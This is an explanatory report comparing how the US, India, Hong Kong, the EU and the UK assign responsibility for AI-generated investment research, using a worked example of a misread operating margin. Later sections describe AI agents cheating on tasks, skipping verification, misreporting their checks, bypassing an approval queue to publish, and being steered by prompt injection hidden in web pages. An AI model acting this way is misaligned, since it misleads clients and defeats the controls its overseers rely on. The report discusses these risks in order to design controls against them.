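| Does it take the firm's interest into account? | Yes, through the bonus | No |
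| What happens if the firm removes its interest and runs the model again? | The ranking changes | The margin is still 14.2% |
| What would the firm have had to correct? | The bonus or its effect | Nothing under this rule |

The firm would also have had to test the second model, and could have passed that test even with the wrong margin still in the note. Its other duties on accuracy would not have changed.

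The proposed rule would have treated some unintentional errors as conflicts of interest. The SEC gave the example of an algorithm that uses current, lower costs for the firm's own products and outdated, higher costs for identical products from other firms. The reverse error, which favours a competitor, would not have been a conflict under the rule, though other duties would still have applied to it.

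The proposed rule would have mattered more if a firm prompted a model to be lenient towards companies the firm hoped to win as banking clients. FINRA's research rules already cover that conflict in published reports on shares, but perhaps not in a chatbot's private notes. The proposal would have covered the prompt in both settings if the customers were retail investors, and disclosure would not have been enough.

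The proposal would not have made any individual responsible for a model-drafted report, because it placed its duties on the firm and did not require anyone to sign individual reports. The SEC asked whether senior staff or technology experts should certify that a firm's written policies met the rule's requirements, but they would not have had to certify that the manufacturer's margin was right.

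## How do other countries assign responsibility for AI-generated research?

India's research rules, unlike the SEC's withdrawn proposal, explicitly make the firm responsible for research that relies on AI. Hong Kong's regulator expects a person to check a model's research before clients see it. The European Union and the United Kingdom, like FINRA, rely mainly on rules that apply whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

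Suppose the broker-dealer from the manufacturer example has offices in all four places and sends its clients the same note, including the 14.2% margin.

### India: the research firm is solely responsible

India's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), added two AI provisions to its *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Research Analysts) Regulations, 2014* on 16 December 2024. Under Regulation 24(7), a research analyst or firm that uses AI tools to serve clients is "solely responsible" for research services based on the tools' output, for its use of data and for compliance with the law. This applies "irrespective of the scale and scenario of adoption", so the firm couldn't defend the manufacturer note by showing that the model had only looked up one figure.

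The same amendment changed the definition of a research analyst, which may matter just as much. The old definition began, as Regulation AC's does, with a person "primarily responsible" for the content of a report, although it also covered entities that issued research. The new one covers any person in the business of providing research services for payment, so regulators and firms in India can decide whether the rules apply without identifying which person prepared a model's report.

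Regulation 24(7) specifies who is responsible but not how careful they must be. Another provision requires firms to "take steps" to ensure that facts in their reports are based on reliable information. A firm that checked the margin with good software and still missed the error could argue that it had taken those steps. SEBI could reply that "solely responsible" would add very little if ordinary care were always a defence. The firm's reading seems more natural, because Regulation 24(7) assigns responsibility without declaring every mistake a violation.

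The word "solely" stops the firm from blaming OpenAI when SEBI asks about the margin, and a vendor might also cite it in its defense if an investor sued. But the provision doesn't prevent the firm from recovering its losses from the vendor under their contract.

Several older or more general Indian rules are stricter than their American counterparts:

- The definition of a research report has no exclusion for notes that reach only a few people, so a chatbot's private note to one of the firm's clients can count as research.
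- A firm that distributes a third party's report must review it for untrue statements of material fact, unless it has no business or contractual relationship with the provider. FINRA asks only about false statements that a firm should notice on reading or already knows about.
- The firm must keep a signed and dated copy of each report, and its rationale for each recommendation, for at least five years. A prompt that reads "write a note on this company" is not much of a rationale.

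Clients also have an easier way to complain, because disputes with a research firm must go to mediation, conciliation or arbitration. A client who relied on the wrong margin when she bought could bring a dispute without first having to allege fraud, though she might not win.

SEBI soon extended the principle to everyone it regulates. Regulation 16C, which TaxGuru reproduces, came into force in early 2025 and makes regulated firms solely responsible for the output of AI tools they rely on, including tools they buy from outside suppliers. SEBI may take enforcement action against firms that break the rule. In *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, the memorandum asking its board to approve the change, SEBI predicted that assigning responsibility would "bring in more seriousness" among firms deploying AI.

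The public version of the memorandum offers no evidence for that prediction and describes no case of a firm escaping responsibility. It lists the uses of AI that firms had reported under a duty dating from 2019, which include surveillance, order execution and customer service, but not research. SEBI was acting in advance of a problem, which is defensible, but it means nobody can compare firms' behaviour before and after.

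Firms still have to report their AI systems. In *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2026), issued in April, India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) asked its members for details covering the period to the end of March.

SEBI evidently doesn't think assigning responsibility is enough. It consulted on broader AI principles in June 2025, and its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in November 2026 that detailed guidelines would come soon. According to Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026), they will cover disclosure, accountability and human oversight of critical decisions. Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reports that SEBI was still preparing them on 21 November. India therefore has a clear rule about who is responsible for the manufacturer note, but no specific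 requirement that a human check it.

### Hong Kong: someone must check the facts first

In a November 2024 circular on generative AI, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) treats the use of a language model to provide investment research, recommendations or advice to clients as "high-risk". *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024), by the law firm Debevoise, describes the requirements that follow from this classification. The most important is that a person must review the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user.

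This requirement deals directly with the manufacturer note. To meet it, the analyst would have to compare at least the important figures with the filing. She might still miss the 14.2%, and the circular sets no target for how many errors reviewers should catch.

The SFC also expects firms to test whether a model gives different answers to prompts that mean the same thing. A firm could ask for the manufacturer's "operating margin" and then for its "operating income as a share of revenue", and see whether the figure changes. This would expose guessing, but a model that reads the same wrong line of the filing every time would still pass, so the factual review is still necessary.

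The Hong Kong SFC's circular on generative AI requires firms to validate a model before using it, monitor it afterwards and document the results. Firms remain accountable for the model's output whatever precautions they take. The circular also covers open-source models and models from outside suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*.

Human review is hardest to apply to a customer chatbot. If 40,000 customers each asked for a private note on the manufacturer, and a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each note, the firm would need 10,000 hours of review and customers would have to wait for their answers. In practice the requirement pushes firms towards chatbots that repeat research somebody has already checked. A&O Shearman notes that the SFC allows some flexibility case by case, but gives surveillance of communications as its example of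 an activity where human review may be impractical. The same allowance might not extend to share tips.

The boundary of the high-risk category is not entirely clear. DigiconAsia points out that firms may struggle to separate client-facing uses of AI from internal ones, such as summarising long documents. If a model extracts the wrong margin for an analyst who then writes the note herself, the firm could argue that a person provided the research. But the client gets the same wrong rating either way, so the firm should still have to check the figure.

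A firm that plans a high-risk use must also comply with the SFC's rules on notifying it of significant changes to its business. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that the SFC repeated this requirement in June 2026. The regulator may therefore learn, before anything goes wrong, that a firm's research comes from a model.

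The SFC is preparing to add to its guidance. It surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that 30% were using AI agents in their operations and another 25% were running trials, according to 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026). The last clause of the headline means "AI can't take the blame for people." Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, said in November that it was impractical for people to review every intermediate step an agent takes, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界. She promised principles-based guidance for more autonomous systems, with stricter safeguards where they advise clients. The check on finished research remains, since it covers only the last step.

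### European Union: name everyone involved and show the sources

EU law doesn't single out AI-generated research, but its general rules require more disclosure about authorship than American rules do. The Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who produces or disseminates an investment recommendation to take reasonable care to present it objectively and to disclose conflicts of interest. Delegated Regulation 2016/958 sets detailed, binding standards for meeting these requirements.

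Under those standards, a recommendation must identify its producer and give the name and job title of every individual involved in producing it. If those individuals work for a company, it must name the company too. This rule works better for a model's report than Regulation AC does, because the producer can be a company. If agents wrote the whole manufacturer note, there might be no individuals to name, but the firm would still have to identify itself as the producer and meet the other duties.

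When people and software write a note together, it is hard to decide who was "involved". The analyst who edited the draft clearly was. The employee who wrote the standing instruction to value manufacturers at 12 times operating income probably was too, since her choice determines every target price, and naming her would tell readers more than naming the model.

The producer must also separate facts from opinions, identify its important sources and flag any source whose reliability is in doubt. It must label forecasts and price targets as such and state the main assumptions behind them. It must substantiate the recommendation if the regulator asks. A firm that tried to name a source for the 14.2% would have to check the filing, where it would find 11.4%. But these rules don't expressly require a human to check, so a firm that let the model fill in its own citations could publish the wrong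 number with a false source.

The regulation also covers more people than American research law. It applies to independent analysts and anyone else who directly proposes a particular investment decision to the public, with some allowances for the press. A subscription website that posts the manufacturer note would fall outside the Advisers Act as a publisher, but would probably have to meet the EU's standards on identity and objectivity. It is much less certain whether a general chatbot's answer to one user counts as a recommendation intended for the public.

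MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, adds conflict rules that resemble FINRA's. Firms must protect analysts from colleagues whose interests might bias the research. A firm can avoid some of these duties by labelling a note as a marketing communication, but it must warn readers that the note doesn't meet the standards for independent research. The note must still be fair, clear and not misleading.

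The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explained in May 2024 how MiFID II applies to AI in services for retail investors. A firm's management body remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA also expects firms to be open with clients about AI's role in investment decisions and to control how staff use public chatbots. Its statement interprets existing duties and doesn't require a person to check each research note.

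The EU's AI Act, which is not a securities law, may require firms to disclose that research is AI-generated. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. A public note on a large bank's solvency might be a matter of public interest, while a private note to pension funds on a small manufacturer probably isn't. The exemption gives firms a reason to review what they publish, although a firm could try to claim it after a very quick look.

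### United Kingdom: a named executive

When it left the EU, the UK kept its own version of the Market Abuse Regulation, including the rules on identifying authors and presenting recommendations objectively. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wrote in 2025 that it didn't plan to introduce extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing rules.

The distinctive British rule requires financial firms to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, so the FCA can identify the executive in charge of a given activity. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the FCA can punish the executive personally, but it must prove that he or she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

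In the manufacturer example, the executive responsible for research would be safe if she had insisted on checks against the filing and looked at how well they worked, but exposed if she had cut the checks to save money. The same distinction applies to a firm's supervision under American law, but the British regime establishes in advance who must explain the decision. Separate conduct rules require most staff to act with due skill, care and diligence, so the FCA could also pursue a careless analyst who sincerely believed the note.

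No published case appears to test this regime on AI-generated research, but one involving outsourced technology is similar in other respects. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 for failures in overseeing a supplier. He had been chief information officer at TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. The case shows that an executive can be personally liable for technology somebody else built. It also shows that enforcement can be slow, since the fine came five years after the failure.

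### The four approaches compared

| | Who is responsible | Must the firm disclose AI use? | What human review is required | Enforcement over AI-generated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | The research analyst or firm, solely | Yes, the extent of use, to clients | None specified; guidelines are due | SEBI has power to act; no published case apparent |
| Hong Kong | The licensed firm, with duties on senior management | Yes, where clients interact with the model | A person must check factual accuracy before the user sees the output | SFC can discipline firms; no published case apparent |
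| European Union | The producer, which must identify itself and the people involved | No rule specific to research; the AI Act may apply to some public text | None specified for research | National regulators can fine; no published case apparent |
| United Kingdom | The firm, and a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps | No general duty | None specified, but its absence could be unreasonable | FCA can fine firms and individuals; no published case apparent |

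The last column makes it hard to say which approach works best. Regulators in these places do punish misconduct. The SFC's highlights for 2025–26 list fines of HK$84.5m against 13 licensed firms and the first jail sentence for an unlicensed influencer who sold investment advice on social media. But they mention no case about AI-generated research.

### What clients learn from disclosure

India and Hong Kong both require firms to disclose AI use, but at different times. An Indian firm must tell clients the extent of its AI use when it gives them the terms and conditions of its research service, according to the law firm Fox Mandal. Investment advisers must do so when they sign a client. In Hong Kong, a firm whose client interface uses an AI model for research must warn users, each time they use the interface, that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate.

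The best argument for disclosure is that clients can't ask sensible questions about a process they don't know exists. If a pension fund learns that an AI model drafts its broker's research notes, it can ask who checks the numbers and switch brokers if it dislikes the answer.

Even so, neither disclosure would help a client much with the manufacturer note. The Indian client may have read months earlier that the firm uses AI "extensively" in drafting, but that applies equally to the notes with correct margins. The Hong Kong warning appears beside every answer, right or wrong, so users will probably stop noticing it. As more firms use models, these statements will also become less useful for telling firms apart.

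A statement of what somebody checked would be more useful. If a report includes the statement "An analyst compared all figures in the valuation with the 2025 annual report", the client has something to rely on, and the regulator can punish the false statement if nobody made the comparison. The EU's rule on sources comes closest to this, though it doesn't mention AI. A reader who sees a page reference beside the 14.2% can check the figure in a minute.

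### Is it better to name AI in the rule?

The case for naming AI in a rule is strongest where the older rule assumes a human author. American lawyers can argue that a report written entirely by AI agents has no research analyst and needs no certification. India's wording leaves almost no room for a similar argument. It also saves the regulator from litigating whether old words fit a new technology, and a compliance officer can show the rule's wording to a manager who thinks the vendor will take the blame. *AI Roulette*, Nakul Dewan's column on SEBI's plans, goes further and supports tiered guidelines as a way to get the benefits of AI while containing risks that are opaque and could be catastrophic.

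One argument for general rules is that firms were nearly always responsible for AI-generated research anyway. IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026) reports SEBI's chairman as saying in August 2026 that regulated firms "would remain responsible" for the tools they use. If "remain" is accurate, SEBI's explicit rule mostly restated the law. The rule also creates disputes over definitions. Regulation 16C's explanation of AI tools can include "any application or software program", which is too broad in the same way as the SEC proposal that reached spreadsheets. Hong Kong has to decide which uses are client-facing. The EU's duty to identify reliable sources raises neither question, because it applies whether a person or an AI tool wrote the research.

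Specific rules can also become outdated quickly. Hong Kong's regulator was planning further guidance for AI agents within two years of its circular. General rules last longer, partly because they leave firms to work out what compliance requires. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what it expects senior managers to do about AI.

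There is little evidence on the effects of either Hong Kong's stricter rules or the general rules in the US. In the SFC's survey, 95% of the groups expected to speed up their use of AI over the next 12 months, so the stricter rules haven't deterred large firms from using it. Under general rules, generative AI use among FINRA's members doubled in a year. The two figures aren't comparable, because the SFC surveyed only large groups and asked about their plans. More importantly, neither figure measures how many wrong numbers reached clients.

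Without that evidence, whether a rule names AI looks less important than whether the duty depends on finding a human author and whether anyone has to check the facts before publication. Neither India's new definition nor the EU's much older one depends on a human author, though only India's research rules mention AI. Hong Kong requires a factual check before publication and India doesn't yet, although both chose explicit rules. A regulator that wanted to stop the 14.2% from reaching clients would do better to copy Hong Kong's check than India's declaration of who is responsible.

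## Where do the rules fall short when an AI agent does the work?

Some American research rules rely on a human author, and others on a human reviewer. In the original manufacturer example, an analyst at least read the model's draft. An AI agent can do the whole job overnight, when no one is at work to read it.

### One night's work

Suppose a broker-dealer rates a manufacturer's shares a sell, with a target price of $54.72, and runs an agent that keeps its research on 1,500 companies up to date. At 9pm the manufacturer files a new annual report. Its revenue is still $2.0bn and its operating margin is still 11.4%, but the agent mistakenly uses a margin of 14.2%, from a table about the company's largest division. It raises the target to $68.16, changes the rating to buy and writes a note explaining the change. By 9.20pm it has emailed the note to 300 institutions and posted it in the firm's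 app for retail customers, but staff don't see it until 7am the next day.

Some clients may have traded by then. FINRA scheduled its trade reporting facilities, which record trades made away from the exchanges, to extend their hours to 23 a day, five days a week, from 6 December 2026.

| What the agent does | Main duty | Who the duty presupposes | Does that person exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts work on the manufacturer | Research managers make the final decisions on coverage (Rule 2241) | A research manager | Yes, if one put the company on the agent's list |
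| Takes the margin from the filing | Procedures for reliable facts (Rule 2241) | Nobody in particular, since the firm owes the duty | Not needed |
| Revises the valuation | Registration of whoever is primarily responsible for the substance (Rule 1220) | A registered analyst | Perhaps the employee who chose the multiple of 12, but nobody that night |
| Changes the rating | A reasonable basis, and no publication in a quiet period (Rule 2241) | Nobody in particular | Not needed |
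| Writes the note | Certification of personal views (Regulation AC) | A research analyst | No |
| Emails institutions | Content standards and the firm's own review procedures (Rule 2210) | Whoever the procedures name | Depends on the firm |
| Posts the note for retail customers | Approval before use (Rule 2210) | A principal or supervisory analyst | Yes, but he is asleep |
| All of the above | A reasonable supervisory system (Rule 3110) | A supervisor with staff to supervise | Yes, but none of his staff did the work |

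The retail posting violates both the current and proposed versions of Rule 2210 because no qualified person reviewed the note first. The emails to institutions needed no advance approval, so fully automated research is mostly an issue for institutional clients.

### Duties written for a person

Regulation AC calls for a natural person to certify that the note reflects her views, but nobody at the firm had a view about the new filing that night. The employee who told the agent to value manufacturers at 12 times operating income was the closest to an author, but she didn't know the rating had changed. The firm itself could try to certify the note as its model's output, though the SEC had fixed formulas in mind when it allowed this.

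Registration has a similar problem. Read literally, Rule 1220 might let a broker-dealer cover 1,500 companies without any registered analysts, since no employee prepared the substance of any report. FINRA would surely resist that reading, but it would then have to decide whether the agent's designer, the person who switched it on or the head of research must register, and the rule offers little guidance. The agent's conduct alone also can't support a federal charge of failure to supervise, because that charge requires a violation by "another person" and the agent isn't a person.

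Conflicts of interest are a less obvious gap. Rule 2241's catch-all duty to disclose material conflicts depends on what people at the firm know or have reason to know, and without an analyst, fewer people's knowledge counts. The firm would still have to make the rule's specific disclosures, such as its own shareholding.

Replacing a human analyst with an AI agent doesn't always leave a gap in the rules. An agent with no brokerage account can't trade against its own recommendations, which analysts are banned from doing, and it has no bonus for bankers to influence. Its instructions can still introduce bias, but Rule 2241's general duty to manage conflicts already covers those instructions.

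### Duties that outpace the people who owe them

The wording of other duties clearly covers an AI agent's work, but the people who owe those duties can't keep up with it. Suppose 200 of the companies the agent covers report results on the same night. At 15 minutes per note, one supervisory analyst would need 50 hours to review them all. To finish the reviews between 5am and 9am, the firm would need 13 supervisory analysts.

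Complying is partly a commercial choice, although firms sometimes describe it as impossible. A firm with 200 ratings to publish could release 40 notes before the market opens and the rest over the following two days, as research departments did before they had agents. It would lose the speed it bought the agent for, but FINRA doesn't guarantee any firm the right to publish all 200 before the market opens.

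Speed causes a different problem for institutional notes, which the firm may review after sending. A review at 7am works reasonably well if clients also start reading then, but not if a client's software read the note at 9.21pm the night before and bought the shares a minute later. Correcting the rating in the morning doesn't reverse the trade.

The agent's reasoning may also be impossible to trace. The firm can log every document the agent opened and every calculation it ran. The log would show that the agent took 14.2% from the division's table, but probably not why it used that table instead of the one for the whole company. The agent can write out its reasons, but as with any model's explanation of its own output, they may not be the actual reasons for its choice.

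It is unclear how much of this the law requires a firm to preserve. FINRA's 2026 report suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and the recordkeeping rules don't clearly cover most of what an agent does before it sends something. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* overstates FINRA's position when it says that firms must be able to reconstruct an automated system's full chain of activity, and that FINRA warns them to control an agent's unauthorised intermediate actions as they would an associated person's. In any case, a reviewer could have found this error without the agent's reasoning, by comparing the note with the company's own income statement.

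### Duties that only need better controls

Existing rules clearly cover much of what went wrong that night. They required the firm to have procedures for getting facts right and to supervise its research business. The firm let an agent publish ratings without any check that could stop it, and FINRA could charge the firm for that.

FINRA's advice on agents mostly concerns controls of this kind. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes agents as a new focus of that year's report. FINRA listed seven risks in it:

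- agents acting without a person validating or approving what they do
- agents going beyond the authority their users gave them or meant to give them
- chains of steps that are hard to trace or explain
- the storage, disclosure or misuse of sensitive data
- general-purpose agents that don't know enough about the industry
- badly designed goals that lead an agent to act against investors or markets
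- the ordinary faults of generative AI, such as hallucination and bias.

It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to put a human in the loop, and how to restrict what the agent can do.

On 27 January, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026), FINRA followed this with a post about the agents its members were starting to use. The post, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes six types: agents that talk to people, write software, detect fraud, watch for market abuse and money laundering, automate business processes, and execute trades. None of them does research, most likely because FINRA's staff hadn't yet come across many research agents, since the post reports conversations with firms and isn't meant as a complete list. It creates no new requirements or exemptions.

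Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, also observes that agents "lack tacit knowledge", which human employees have. An analyst who had covered the manufacturer for ten years would be suspicious if its margin jumped by 2.8 points while revenue stayed flat, and she would check again before doing anything else. An agent might do the same, but the firm can't assume it will, so the firm should write a rule that the agent must stop if the margin moves by more than a point.

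FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Almazora reports that its suggested practices include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing customers' accounts. These limits are sensible for most agents, but the overnight agent could have stayed out of all those systems and still sent the wrong rating to 300 institutions, because it needed only the filing and the mailing list. For a research agent, the most important system to restrict is the publishing system, which the report's advice on narrow access is broad enough to cover.

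FINRA also warned that agents can compound hallucinated errors. The overnight agent misread one margin, which led it to set the wrong price target and then the wrong rating, which it defended in fluent prose. A later step that checked whether the rating matched the target would have missed the error. Small failure rates also add up. If an agent takes 30 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, it gets all 30 right only about 74% of the time.

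Outsiders may cause errors deliberately. InvestmentNews mentions prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system will read, and quotes a security executive who expects prompts to become "the new malware". A research agent reads whatever companies and websites publish, so a promoter could hide a line on a web page telling agents to rate a share as a buy. Unlike an agent's ordinary mistakes, this would involve a person who intends to deceive, but that person would not work for the broker-dealer. The firm would still have to explain why its agent followed the hidden instruction.

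### Agents that break their instructions

Telling the agent to leave every rating change in a queue until morning solves the problem only if the agent does as it is told. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. As of early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the concern that such behaviour could matter more when the stakes are higher.

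If those rates carried over to 200 research notes a night, the agent would cheat on one or two of them with the best of the three models and about 37 with the worst. The rates may not carry over, since research tasks differ from Gray Swan's, and cheating doesn't always produce a wrong number. But a research agent could take the same kinds of shortcuts that researchers test for. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models chances to skip verification steps, and an agent writing a research note could skip one by not comparing a margin with the filing.

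Agents may also misreport what they did. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results for five models on hacking exercises with set limits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each model broke the limits in 7.8% to 14.1% of its 475 runs, and that when asked afterwards, the models said that doing so was wrong less than half the time. Those models are older than the best ones now available, and hacking exercises probably encourage rule-breaking more than spreadsheet work does. The institute has since had a more serious failure. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that agents in one evaluation went beyond their task and acted against real people.

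Given this evidence, an instruction in a prompt is a weak control for a research department. If the agent must not publish rating changes, it shouldn't have a password that allows it to publish them. The firm also shouldn't accept the agent's own statement that it checked the margin. The software that opens the filing has to create the log, so that the log records whether the agent actually looked.

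Suppose the firm relied on the prompt anyway, the approval queue returned an error, and the agent found the mailing list and sent the note. The firm might argue that under *Janus* no one made the statement, because nobody with authority over the note decided to publish it. That argument is unlikely to succeed, since the firm gave the agent the means to send research in its name. It would probably also hurt the firm under Rule 3110, because it amounts to admitting that the firm couldn't control its own mailing list.

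### Does the firm always answer?

Many compliance lawyers would say that none of this leaves a gap, because the broker-dealer is responsible for its communications whoever or whatever writes them. On this view, FINRA can hold the firm responsible for the overnight note without asking which human wrote it.

The firm is still accountable when an AI agent does the work, but being accountable to FINRA for an unreasonable system doesn't by itself make it liable to a fund that bought the shares at 9.22pm. The fund would usually have to prove that somebody at the firm was at least reckless. If the firm had decent controls that failed once, FINRA might not have a strong case either.

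Defenders of the present rules can correctly reply that a human analyst who honestly misread the same table would leave the fund in the same position, so for honest mistakes, using an agent changes less than it seems to. It changes more when the agent does something that would count as dishonest in a person, such as recording a check that never happened. A human analyst who knowingly published a number on that basis could face a fraud charge, but if an agent does it, regulators can assign responsibility only on the basis of the firm's controls and its managers' state of mind.

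It is hard to estimate how much deterrence is lost when an AI agent does an analyst's work. Regulators have seldom punished analysts for wrong numbers, and suspending a person won't deter an agent. Regulators can fine the firm, but the fine falls on its shareholders, and the manager who removed the checks to save money may have left by then.

The view also assumes that a regulated firm is using the agent. If a subscription website used the same agent, the site's operator would probably count as a publisher and owe readers very little beyond not defrauding them.

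### What could guidance fix, and what needs a new rule?

Regulators can issue guidance quickly, but it can only explain a duty that already exists. When FINRA files a rule change, the SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to decide. FINRA plans to file its changes to Rule 2210 in the second quarter of 2027, so approval could come as late as early 2028. A rule on research agents would take longer because nobody has drafted one yet. Regulation AC is an SEC rule, so FINRA can't amend it, and only Congress can change the words "another person" in the Exchange Act.

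| Remedy | What guidance could do | What would need a rule or a statute |
|---|---|---|
| A named human owner | Explain that every agent's work needs an assigned supervisor | FINRA rule to make the owner personally answerable for the agent's output |
| Certification by the firm | Extend the SEC's 2003 explanation to language models | SEC rule to make firms certify what somebody checked |
| Graded autonomy | Suggest thresholds for institutional research | FINRA rule to let any retail research go out without prior review |
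| Disclosure of authorship | Encourage it | FINRA rule to require it |
| Registration and testing | Recommend tests, as FINRA already does | FINRA rule to register designers or require a test; probably a statute to make an agent itself a registrant |
| Stricter liability for the firm | Very little | FINRA rule for discipline; statute to give investors damages under federal law without proof of scienter |

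Naming an owner is the easiest of these, because Rule 3110 already makes firms name supervisors and state what each is responsible for. FINRA could say in a notice that this includes the work of agents. It could also add a firmer duty through its project to modernise the supervision rules, which has roundtables in the second and third quarters of 2026. The danger is that firms name an owner just to have someone to blame. Someone nominally responsible for research on 1,500 companies can't read it all. She can check the agent's error rate, refuse an update and switch the agent off, and the firm shouldn't name her as owner unless she has the power to do these things.

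Certification by the firm would close the gap in Regulation AC, but it would achieve almost nothing with the certificate's present wording. The overnight note would have qualified, because it accurately reflected the firm's model. A more useful certificate would state that a named person, or a process the firm has tested, compared every figure behind the rating with the filing. The SEC would have to amend the rule to require this, and would need to be careful that firms didn't attach the new certificate as automatically as the old one.

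Graded autonomy means letting the agent act alone where mistakes matter little and requiring a person to review its work where they matter a lot. A firm can already do this for institutional research. It might let the agent update tables and republish an unchanged rating, but hold for review any note that changes a rating or moves a price target by more than 10%. The overnight agent raised its target by about 25%, so the firm would have held its note.

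But these thresholds catch only errors that change the target or rating. Suppose the firm had correctly rated the shares a buy on a margin of 14.2%, and the new annual report showed a fall to 11.4%. An agent that read last year's column by mistake would leave the target and rating unchanged, and the note would go out without review. Clients would still see a buy rating on shares the firm should now rate a sell. A firm that varies its agent's autonomy in this way therefore also has to check some of the notes that report no change, which is tedious and easy to neglect.

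A disclosure that reads "No person reviewed this note" is fair to readers, who can then decide how much to trust the note. But it may also protect the firm from a claim under *Omnicare*, because readers could no longer say they expected a more careful inquiry. If FINRA required this disclosure, FINRA should also state that it doesn't reduce any other duty.

Registering the people who design research agents makes more sense than registering the agents as analysts. A current model could probably pass the analyst exams, but that would reveal little about how often it takes a margin from the wrong table. Barring a model would also have little effect, because the firm could switch to another the same day. FINRA already requires the people who design algorithmic trading strategies to register. A matching provision for research would cover the woman who chose the multiple of 12, and it would settle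 which employee is responsible when nobody writes the individual note.

Testing is more useful than registration if the firm tests its whole system and not just the model. Gray Swan's scores can help a firm choose a model, but the firm's own instructions and tools will change how that model behaves. A good test would use old filings with known answers and include traps, such as a division's margin printed above the company's. FINRA could recommend such a test now, but requiring a particular pass mark would need a rule, and FINRA would have to justify the number.

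Stricter liability would give the fund that bought at 9.22pm a claim. The SEC can't impose it by rewriting Rule 10b-5, because the Supreme Court found the scienter requirement in the underlying statute. Congress would have to act, perhaps along the lines of the 2023 Senate bill, which would have let firms avoid liability by showing they had taken reasonable precautions. This could give firms a substantial incentive to check their notes. If one note in a hundred contained an error that cost clients $30,000, the expected loss would be $300 a note, slightly more than the cost of half an hour of an analyst's time at the SEC's rate. An automated comparison with the filing costs far less and would pay for itself even if such errors were much rarer.

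The usual objection to the strict rule is that firms would stop covering small companies, where research earns little but an error can cost as much as one about a large company. A more awkward problem is deciding which research the rule should cover. If it applied only to research that no person had reviewed, the cheapest way for a firm to avoid it would be to pay someone to approve 200 notes in a morning without reading them.
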